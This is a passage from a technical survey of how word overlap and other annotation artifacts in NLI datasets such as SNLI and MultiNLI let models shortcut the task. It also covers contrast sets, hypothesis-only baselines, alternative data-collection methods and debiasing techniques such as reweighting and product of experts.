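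For inference, Kaushik and colleagues tested their models only on SNLI and its revised pairs. Models could succeed there by learning how this group of workers edits sentences. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models on other data. Models trained on the revised pairs did not generalise better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and they were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. The revised pairs are therefore more convincing as test data than as training data.

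### Scoring a group of near-copies together

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed adding such edits to test sets as a routine step. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer. Formally, if d measures the distance between two examples, the set around an example x is a sample of labelled examples (x′, y′) with

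d(x, x′) < ε

for some small ε. In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge what counts as a small but meaningful change. They recommend that a dataset's own creators write the edits, without checking which ones fool a particular model.

Their main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. When a pair has opposite labels, a model that gives the same answer despite the edit gets half of the examples right, but its consistency is zero.

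Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. None was SNLI or MultiNLI, but some of the tasks are similar. In PERSPECTRUM, a model must decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and changing "worn" to "banned" in a claim about school uniforms reverses the answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 90.3% on the original examples to 85.7% on the contrast set, with a consistency of 78.8%.

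The drop was larger on NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photos. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was 30.1%. With about two altered examples per set, consistency would be roughly 29% if the model's successes within a set were unrelated, so getting one sentence right did little to predict whether the model would get its near-copy right.

People did not have the same difficulty. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. A contrast set can reveal that a model fails, but a model that passes may still go wrong on a small edit that the set doesn't include.

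Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, applied the same idea to negation. They built NaN-NLI, a test suite of 258 pairs, by making small changes to sentences from a grammar reference book to produce the hypotheses. In one pair, "I found his story not wholly convincing" becomes "I found his story wholly not convincing". Moving one word produces a contradiction with a containment of 1.

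The type of edit is a poor guide to the label in NaN-NLI. Adding or removing a negative word accounts for 32% of the edits in contradictions, 27% in entailments and 33% in neutral pairs. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.58 on NaN-NLI, compared with 0.86 on MultiNLI's own pairs with negation. (F1 combines how often a model's answers for a label are right with the share of that label's pairs it finds, and 1 is perfect.) In most of its errors, the model answered "entailment". It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises.

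### Edits that should leave the label alone

A model should also keep its answer when an edit makes no difference to the reasoning. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) tests this by taking a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis and replacing it with the same new word in each. For example, a yellow dog running in a field entails a yellow dog running outdoors, and the entailment still holds if "yellow" is changed to "teenage" in both.

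The replacements come from masked language models, which predict a missing word from its context. A new word has to pass several filters:

- The model must consider it at least as likely in that position as the original word.
- It must be the same part of speech, and it must not already occur in the sentence.
- It must pass these checks in both the premise and the hypothesis.

The researchers kept only original pairs with at least 20 variants. In a final sample of 100 variants per dataset, they judged 91% of the SNLI variants and at least 98% of the MultiNLI ones to be both fluent and logically sound.

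Accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the original pairs. To test consistency, Zgreabăn and colleagues counted an original pair as correct only if a model got at least a certain share of its variants right. They then found the share at which this stricter score equals the model's ordinary accuracy on the originals. This share would be 100% for a perfectly consistent model, but it was about 50% for most models. BERT-large, trained on SNLI, reached 58% on the matched part of MultiNLI, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% on the mismatched part, the best result there. When models had to get at least 60% of the variants right, their scores were significantly below their ordinary accuracy.

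A model can have a figure of around 50% and still get most variants right. For example, it might be right on 90 of 100 original pairs, each with 20 variants, and get all the variants right for 80 pairs, 11 of 20 for another ten, and 2 of 20 for the last ten. The two scores match at 55%, because 90 pairs have at least that share of their variants right, yet the model is right on about 87% of all variants. The measure shows that some pairs are unstable but not how many.

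Variants with a new verb were generally harder than those with a new noun, and those with a new adjective were the easiest. The only prompted language models in the study were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both small models from 2024, so the results are little evidence of how today's strongest systems would perform.

Word overlap can't explain why a model's answers differ across MERGE's variants. Replacing a shared word in both sentences leaves containment and sentence length unchanged, so a model that relied only on overlap would give every variant the same answer. MERGE therefore detects sensitivity to irrelevant words, while a test such as NaN-NLI can detect the opposite failure, in which a model doesn't respond to a small word that changes the meaning.

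## When is a link between overlap and label a fault in the data?

In MultiNLI, about nine in ten hypotheses that use only their premise's words are entailments. Researchers disagree about whether such a link between overlap and label is always a fault. The strict view is that any single feature that predicts the label is a flaw, because a model can use it to find the answer without working out what the sentences mean. Critics reply that some features are real evidence about the label, and that removing every such link would also remove useful knowledge.

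### The case against any single clue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for the strict view. They start from the idea that the meaning of a text comes from combining many pieces, each of which is nearly uninformative by itself. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated review, so a competent speaker of English would not call a review positive because of that word alone. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. For every feature x and label y,

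p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

With three labels, each should have a probability of one third, whichever feature is present. They argue that a model that learns a departure from this has learned about people's habits rather than how words form meaning.

They mostly treat single words as features and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, also include word pairs, hypothesis length and word overlap between hypothesis and premise. By this standard, MultiNLI's 2,158 entailments with full overlap would need 4,316 neutral or contradictory hypotheses to balance them, but McCoy and colleagues found 261.

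Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of a biased writer to explain how such gaps arise. There are two labels, and the writer draws examples from a pool where the feature is equally common under both. If an example combines the feature with the disfavoured label, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws another. Among the examples with the feature, the favoured label's share is then

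1 / (2 − r).

This share is 1/2 for an unbiased writer, 2/3 if r is 1/2, and 1 if the writer always rejects. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't bring it back to 1/2. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people really write this way.

With three labels and the same rejection rate r for both disfavoured ones, the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2r). McCoy and colleagues' counts then give an r of about 0.94, as if writers had rejected 94% of the non-entailed sentences they could have made from the premise's words. But this assumes that the original pool had twice as many non-entailed sentences as entailed ones, which critics of the strict view would question.

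### A test for deviations from chance

To check whether a deviation could be accidental, Gardner and colleagues take the n examples with a feature and compare a label's observed rate, p̂, with its chance rate, p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The cut-off for words in SNLI is a z of about 5, which accounts for testing 28,000 words at once. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds the cut-off if about 57% of its uses have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times exceeds it at about 36%. This is why the test found many more suspicious words than earlier rankings by pointwise mutual information. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for neutral.

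Neither team calculated z for full overlap in MultiNLI, but it can be calculated from the published counts. The observed rate is 2,158/2,419, or 0.892, and the standard error is 0.0096, so the rate is about 58 standard errors above one third (z ≈ 58). If there were three times as many exceptions, z would still be about 46. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each worker wrote many of them, but that can't explain a z this large.

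A clue can have a high z and still help predict few labels. Full overlap is so rare in MultiNLI that following the rule raises accuracy only 0.3 percentage points above random guessing. The statistic also grows with dataset size. With four times as many pairs in the same proportions, z would double to about 117, although the data would be no more biased.

### Links that need no biased writer

Eisenstein (2022), *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a feature can predict a label even if nobody is biased, using restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose reviewers negate their adjectives a tenth of the time, whether or not they liked the food. Nine out of ten reviews containing "delicious" are then positive. The word would be uninformative only if reviewers wrote "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein concludes that individual features will nearly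 always predict labels to some extent, so we need another way to decide which links are faults.

The alternative is to ask whether changing the feature would change the correct label. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in a particular review leaves the opinion the same. Eisenstein therefore regards the link with "pizza" as an artifact that researchers should remove. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", by contrast, changes the opinion. Researchers need knowledge of the task to tell the two cases apart, because statistics alone aren't enough.

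Word overlap is hard to classify as either a fault in the data or a legitimate feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, consider it necessary for entailment but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor". Because replacing a shared word at random usually changes the label, they argue that even an ideal model should use overlap, though not by itself.

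This conclusion depends on the choice of replacements. "The performer compensated the physician" shares only "the" with the premise but still follows from it. The label depends on what the words mean, and repeating a word is the easiest way to keep its meaning. Overlap is therefore better described as useful evidence for entailment than as a requirement.

Word overlap is only limited evidence of entailment. In SciNLI, a dataset of sentences from published papers, overlap is almost as high for contrasting pairs as for entailments, so shared words hardly help to decide whether two sentences agree. In the first PASCAL challenge, the link reversed at very high overlap. The nearly fixed link at full overlap in SNLI and MultiNLI is therefore probably due in large part to the writing task.

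The 2021 survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes a similar situation, in which negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

### Can a dataset be too balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, agree that any feature can mislead a model but doubt that balancing is the remedy, because balancing single words leaves clues in combinations of words. Their example is a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the definition of a competency problem. But a model can label all four phrases correctly by memorising them, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it may get "not very good" wrong.

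Balancing combinations of features, as well as single features, can remove what a model should learn. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. If the dataset is balanced so that each combination appears equally often with each label, the features no longer predict the label at all. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to text. If a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest document, a model can learn nothing from it. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts but keeps the useful information.

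In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted the examples in real training data so that thousands of common words became less predictive of a label. The links between single words and labels weakened, but some links between word pairs and labels became stronger. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained.

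Deleting examples can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word is left mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue against contradiction. Deletion also removes correct examples that the model could have learned from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that perfectly balanced data would prevent a model from learning default assumptions, which people need because texts leave so much out. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume this unless the text suggests otherwise.

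This argument is weaker for word overlap than for gifts. If someone knew only that one sentence repeated part of another, guessing "entailment" might be sensible. But an NLI model is given both sentences in full, so a default adds no useful information for deciding whether "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge."

The disagreement is partly about what the data are for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for a program that only has to sort reviews, but they object to treating the program's success as evidence of understanding. For a test of inference, their standard is the more convincing one for pairs with full overlap, because a model can get nine in ten of those MultiNLI pairs right without considering word order. For training data, requiring equal overlap under every label seems too strict. The more serious fault there is the shortage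 of counterexamples, because training then does little to teach a model when the overlap rule fails.

### If the label can be guessed, does the model guess?

Gururangan and colleagues found that models trained on both sentences did much better on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could label correctly, and concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI, similarly treats such a classifier's success as a sign that models learn to exploit clues in the hypothesis. But the classifier is a separate model that could learn only from the hypothesis, and a model trained on both sentences may have learned something else.

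Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, once with both the premise and hypothesis (91% accuracy) and once with only the hypothesis (70%). They then chose test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. One researcher rewrote each premise to change the pair's label, leaving the hypothesis as it was, and the other checked the result.

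For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a lush green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. This edit can't change the hypothesis-only model's prediction, because the model's input is the same. The table gives the accuracy of the model given both sentences, with 50 edited pairs for each change of label.

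| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so the model used the premise in most cases even though it could often have guessed the original label without it. A word-based classifier that saw both sentences scored only 16%, which suggests that the edits hadn't introduced obvious new clues. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results, 75% and 76%, on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

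The 42% is a clear exception. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail or purpose, and these clues may have outweighed the new premise. The edited pairs may also have been harder, since a premise has to be quite specific to entail such a detail. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can use the premise despite the clues, but it doesn't rule out that the clues have an effect.

A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), got less reassuring results for MultiNLI. It replaced the premise in pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction with a random premise from the same dataset, then measured how often the model changed its answer accordingly. The new pair should nearly always be neutral, and the old answer was wrong in all 50 MultiNLI pairs checked by hand.

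Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time when its supposed basis was removed. On RTE, a two-label dataset from the PASCAL challenges, the range was 97% to 100%. RTE has weaker clues in its hypotheses, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, with only two labels, the test covers just the pairs that a model has called entailments. It therefore can't detect a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "never".

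A strong clue in the data did not always lead to this behaviour. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, part of the input is enough to predict many answers, yet models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better on MultiNLI, where the larger version changed its answer less often than the smaller one in five of six model families. RoBERTa-large, for instance, changed its answer 70% of the time and RoBERTa-base 73%. The large version relies much less on overlap in HANS, so a model can evidently rely less on one clue without relying less on another.

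Neither study measures reliance on word overlap. A model that matches words between the premise and the hypothesis uses the premise, so its prediction can change with a new premise even if it isn't using the meaning of either sentence. Elazar and colleagues note that a model relying on overlap could score almost perfectly on their test, because two randomly paired sentences rarely share many words.

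### Other evidence that a model uses a clue

Serrano and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on pairs where a word has its usual label with its accuracy on pairs where it doesn't. In SNLI's training data, for example, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. They then calculate the probability of a difference at least this large if the model's errors were spread randomly over both groups. For RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on SNLI, that probability was below one in a quadrillion. This is strong evidence that the accuracies differ, but pairs with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled.

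Gardner and colleagues tested a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, by giving it a single word in place of the two sentences. On average, the probability it gave to entailment was 14.7 points higher for words strongly linked to that label than for weakly linked words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the associations, but a one-word input is so unnatural that the results may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

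The main evidence that models use overlap comes from HANS, where they accepted nearly every full-overlap hypothesis whether or not it followed from the premise. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a test also introduces other difficulties, including passives and adverbs like "probably". RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with a containment above 0.8. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Another possible reason is that HANS hypotheses contain no new words, while most high-overlap, non-entailed hypotheses in MultiNLI contain at least one.

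Joshi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label. The model still did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. Poor accuracy on low-overlap entailments is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

### A failed guess does not clear the dataset

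A dataset may still contain many shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F) in SNLI pairs, so that the two words together reveal the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
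|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. A model given both can determine the label from them without using the rest of the text. The code words also pass Gardner and colleagues' single-feature test, unless their combination counts as a feature. Word overlap is like these codes in that it can be measured only by using both sentences.

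Feng and colleagues also looked for a real clue of this kind in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the pairs the first version got wrong. In one of the newly solved pairs, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The most similar training examples include premises in which children smile at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries.

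The noun is slightly useful to a human reader, although it isn't supposed to be. People often smile for cameras, so "camera" is weak evidence against crying, much like the defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to keep. Some of the gain may also come from overlap, because the model can detect whether the noun reappears in the hypothesis.

### What each check can establish

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
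|---|---|---|
| Full overlap has a high z | The link with the label is not due to chance | Whether it is a fault, and whether a model uses it |
| A hypothesis-only classifier beats the most common label | The hypotheses contain clues to the label | Whether a model that sees both sentences uses them |
| A hypothesis-only classifier fails | This classifier found no usable clue in the hypotheses | Clues it could not learn, and clues such as overlap that need both sentences |
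| A model responds correctly to a new premise | It uses the premise in those cases | Whether it matches words or understands them |
| A model accepts full-overlap hypotheses whether or not they follow | Its answers fit the overlap heuristic | How much unfamiliar grammar contributes |
| A model's answer changes when only the overlap changes | It uses overlap | Whether it could find the label without it |

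The last check follows a principle from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that locate errors in an AI agent's work. The study moves one clue within a record of that work while leaving the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue. The equivalent for overlap would be to replace a shared word in the hypothesis with a synonym, but few words have exact synonyms, and a model may change its answer only because it handles the synonym poorly.

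## What reduces the overlap clue or models' reliance on it?

Researchers have tried to weaken the overlap clue by changing how people write or choose hypotheses, and to reduce models' reliance on it by changing how they are trained. Contrary to what one might expect, encouraging writers to copy the premise made overlap less informative, while a method that involved no writing made it more informative.

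### Letting writers edit the premise

In 2020, Bowman and colleagues compared several versions of the MultiNLI writing task, collecting 8,500 training pairs with each. In the standard version, annotators wrote their three hypotheses in empty boxes. In another, each box already contained the premise, and annotators edited it to fit the label. For example, one premise described a standpoint said to "promote Deaf people's right to collective space within society". To make a contradiction, the annotator changed "promote" to "demote" and cut the end of the sentence.

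The table compares these versions with a third, in which the premise was a whole paragraph. The shares of new words are estimates from average word counts.

| | New words, entailment | New words, neutral | New words, contradiction | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 22% | 43% | 39% | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 18% | 32% | 26% | 48.3% | 70.3 |
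| Editing the premise | 17% | 25% | 22% | 40.4% | 69.6 |

Editing led to more copying under every label, but the increase was largest for neutral and contradictory hypotheses. The share of new words was about 17 to 21 points higher for those two labels than for entailment in free writing, but only 5 to 9 points higher with editing. High overlap is therefore a weaker clue to the label, although the edited dataset probably contains more near-copies and would score worse than MultiNLI on a count of trivial edits.

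Clues in the hypothesis alone also became weaker. In the freely written data, 91% of the uses of "never" were in contradictions, while the most predictive word in the edited data, "years", had 56% of its uses in neutral hypotheses. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points. A likely reason is that all three hypotheses started as the same text, so they shared its subject and style whatever their label. Noisier labels can't explain the drop, because a model that saw both sentences lost only about two points.

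Edited hypotheses did differ in length by label. Neutral ones averaged 17.0 words, compared with about 15 for the other labels, presumably because writers added a detail to an otherwise unchanged premise. Freely written hypotheses had almost the same average length under all three labels.

The starting text apparently has to be the premise itself to reduce the overlap clue. When the boxes held a different but similar sentence, hypothesis-only accuracy fell to 45.1%, but 25% of the words in entailments and 48% of those in neutral hypotheses did not appear in the premise. That gap is about as wide as in free writing.

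The main purpose of the experiment was to test whether the data help with other tasks, and the last column of the table shows the results. Bowman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set of pairs, then on each of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Free writing gave the best average score. Editing scored lower, but still above the 67.3 that RoBERTa reached without any inference data. With XLNet, another pretrained model, editing was only 0.7 points behind free writing.

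Bowman and colleagues conclude that an open-ended task encourages useful creativity and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They suggest that their other versions of the task may be more useful for building tests. Kaushik and colleagues' revised pairs were also more convincing as test data than as training data. Transfer scores do not measure reliance on overlap, and Bowman and colleagues did not test their models on HANS, so it is unknown whether training on edited premises weakens the overlap heuristic.

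### Pairing sentences that already exist

Vania and colleagues collected sentence pairs without having anyone write hypotheses. In their main method, a program searched news or Wikipedia text for sentences similar to a given one and ranked the matches by features such as shared words, names and grammatical subjects. Crowd workers then labelled the top-ranked pairs. The second method paired English Wikipedia sentences with matching ones in another language, which a program translated into English. The same budget paid for about twice as many pairs as when workers wrote the hypotheses.

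| Average Jaccard overlap (%) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | 25.2 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Written, from Wikipedia | 31.2 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| Paired by similarity, Wikipedia | 52.7 | 29.7 | 31.7 |
| Paired by similarity, news | 46.6 | 23.0 | 21.8 |
| Paired by translation | 41.3 | 24.6 | 20.0 |

Entailments in the written Wikipedia pairs have about 8 points more overlap than the other pairs. In the Wikipedia pairs matched by similarity, the difference is more than 20 points.

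This is probably because two independently written sentences rarely entail each other unless they are nearly identical. In one entailed pair, two news sentences about the owner of Burger King differ only in whether they call another of its companies a "US frozen foods manufacturer" or a "US food group". Non-entailed pairs are easier to find, since two sentences can share a subject and some of their structure while describing different events. A cap on overlap, like the one in MPE, would exclude many of the near-duplicates.

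The paired data did not produce better models. RoBERTa averaged 53.8% over nine inference test sets after training on paired Wikipedia sentences and 53.6% after training on written ones. With news text, its average was almost four points lower after training on paired sentences than on written ones. Training on the paired data before five other language tasks lowered RoBERTa's average score on those tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training on the written data first changed it by half a point at most. BERT improved slightly with either kind of data.

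Vania and colleagues suspect that the stronger link between overlap and entailment hurt their models. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect. Workers also agreed less about the paired sentences. They reached no majority label for 12% to 16% of those test pairs, compared with 10% to 13% of the written ones.

### Filtering out pairs that a simple model can solve

For the Southeast Asian dataset *SEA-NLI*, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote both sentences in each pair. To prevent known clues, the prompt forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, forbade contradictions made by adding "not", and limited differences in length. Two classifiers then checked for easy pairs. One was a simple model that counted words, and the other was DeBERTa, a pretrained model already trained on inference. If either labelled a pair correctly, GPT-5.2 rewrote it.

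Only 2.1% of the 23,712 candidates passed the first round, and the researchers stopped after three more rounds. The "normal" set contains pairs that passed without rewriting, and the "hard" set contains rewritten pairs. Native speakers from eight countries checked the final pairs and changed 8.9% of the labels.

To see how much of the overlap clue remained, the researchers used a rule that labeled the hypotheses with the highest Jaccard overlap as entailment, those with medium overlap as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral. A second rule assigned the labels in the same order, from the longest hypotheses to the shortest. The scores are F1 scores averaged across the labels, weighted by how common each label is.

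| | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from overlap | 56.95% | 54.09% | 39.66% |
| Guessing from length | 51.02% | 39.02% | 54.04% |

The instructions to GPT-5.2 evidently did not remove the clue, since guessing from overlap scored 57% before filtering. Filtering lowered the score by only three points. Most of the drop appears in the hard set, where the pairs were both rewritten and filtered.

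However, guessing from length works better on the hard set than it did before filtering. The researchers attribute this to an excess of entailments, since the length rule labels the longest hypotheses as entailments. The change in label proportions also makes overlap scores harder to compare across sets, so a weaker clue may not explain the whole drop to 39.66%.

Filtering out pairs that a model labels correctly has a more general problem. DeBERTa may label a pair correctly by using the meaning of both sentences, and the filter discards that pair along with the ones DeBERTa solved by a shortcut. The remaining pairs are hard for DeBERTa, but they may still contain clues.

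### Writing against a model

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses that a trained model would label wrongly. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model on the enlarged data for the next round's writers to fool. If a model relies on overlap, a writer can fool it with a near-copy that doesn't follow, or with an entailment in entirely new words. The method could therefore supply the counterexamples that ordinary writers rarely produce.

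Training on ANLI instead of MultiNLI raises scores on HANS only slightly. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) report that the large version of RoBERTa scored 78.1% on HANS after training on MultiNLI and 80.6% after training on ANLI's own pairs. It scored 77.9% after training on both, which is no improvement over MultiNLI alone.

Clues in the hypotheses did not disappear either. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from a mixture of SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI, then tested it on ANLI. With 8,500 training pairs, the model scored 34.3%, about chance. With all 1.1 million pairs, it scored 53.2%, not far below the 61.5% of a model that saw both sentences. A hypothesis-only test with a small training set can therefore miss these clues.

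Liu and colleagues list further objections to adversarial writing. The data depend heavily on which model the writers were trying to fool and can become less varied. An estimated 58% of ANLI's pairs also require outside knowledge, and using it is arguably a different skill from judging what a sentence implies.

### Language models as writers

For the dataset WANLI, Liu and colleagues had a language model write the pairs and people check them, in four steps:

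1. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. For each chosen pair, they found four others with the same label that RoBERTa represented in a similar way.
2. They showed each group of five to a version of GPT-3, which wrote new pairs on the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between stages of its training.
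4. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or reject it.

GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied" from a pair about a 5 percent chance that a part is free of defects. Some of the new contradictions are near-copies. In one, the premise gives directions that start at a park's southern entrance and lead south, and the hypothesis has them start at the northern entrance and lead north.

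Training on WANLI's 102,885 pairs instead of the nearly four times larger MultiNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 78.1% to 89.3%. When Liu and colleagues trained on both datasets together, accuracy reached only 82.0%, so adding MultiNLI's crowdsourced pairs undid most of the gain. Supplementing MultiNLI with some 90,000 altered, high-overlap SNLI pairs raised accuracy by just one point, so high overlap alone evidently does not make training examples useful. Pairs that closely resemble those in HANS work much better, but mainly on the constructions they contain.

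WANLI's hypotheses also contain weaker clues to the label than MultiNLI's. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues also compared premises and hypotheses by similarity of meaning, not by shared words. Entailed hypotheses were still the most similar to their premises, but the similarity scores for the three labels overlapped much more than in MultiNLI.

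However, WANLI introduced new clues. Words with no obvious connection to the labels, such as "second" and "was", help predict them, perhaps because GPT-3 saw a slightly different prompt for each label. Some labels can also be predicted from the premise alone, which cannot happen in MultiNLI because each premise there has a hypothesis for every label. Liu and colleagues could not afford to repeat the process with individual steps left out, so it is unclear which step produced the gain on HANS.

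Without such selection and checking, a language model can produce stronger clues than crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on hypotheses that language models wrote from the SNLI instructions. Without seeing the premise, BERT correctly labelled 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the crowd workers'.

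The clues came from the models' repeated wording, not from bad labels. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs and 93% in a sample from SNLI. GPT-4's clues also resemble the crowd workers' but are more concentrated. A classifier trained on crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on new ones from crowd workers.

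These results concern the hypothesis alone and may not hold for the overlap clue. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote the entailment "People are outdoors" and the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool". The entailment shares one of its three words with the premise, and the contradiction shares four of its seven. This is only one example, but a model that repeats the premise's opening in its contradictions could weaken the link between overlap and entailment while making the label easier to guess from the hypothesis alone.

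### Giving easy pairs less weight

Changing the training method lets researchers keep their existing data. One option is to make pairs count less if a clue gives away their label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, estimate how probable each label is from the hypothesis alone and weight every pair by

1 / p(correct label | hypothesis).

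Suppose hypotheses of a certain kind are contradictions 80% of the time and have each of the other two labels 10% of the time. The contradictions get a weight of 1.25 and the other examples a weight of 10. Since 0.8 × 1.25 and 0.1 × 10 both equal 1, each label has the same total weight. In practice, the researchers limit the largest weights because a small error in a low probability would change them a lot.

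With moderate limits, the accuracy of a model trained on SNLI rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on pairs the classifier gets right. With similarly moderate limits, accuracy also rose on SICK and JOCI, two datasets built in other ways, whether the model had trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. Three of the four gains were only about half a percentage point, and the fourth was from 41.2% to 48.6%, on JOCI after training on MultiNLI.

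Weighting works only if the data contain enough exceptions to the overlap clue. McCoy and colleagues counted so few non-entailed pairs with full overlap in MultiNLI that each would need the weight of 16 or 17 entailed pairs to balance the three labels.

### Product of experts

A widely used alternative is product of experts, which trains the main model together with a deliberately limited one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a "bias model" that sees only the clue. For overlap, its inputs include whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, what percentage of them do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. They then freeze this model and train the main one on the combined prediction

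p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Here p is the main model's probabilities and b is the bias model's. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1, so the formula is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results. After training, the researchers discard the bias model and use only the main model.

Take a pair with full overlap, for which the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. If the main model is still undecided, with one third for each label, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. Training then raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label:

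| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.9 |

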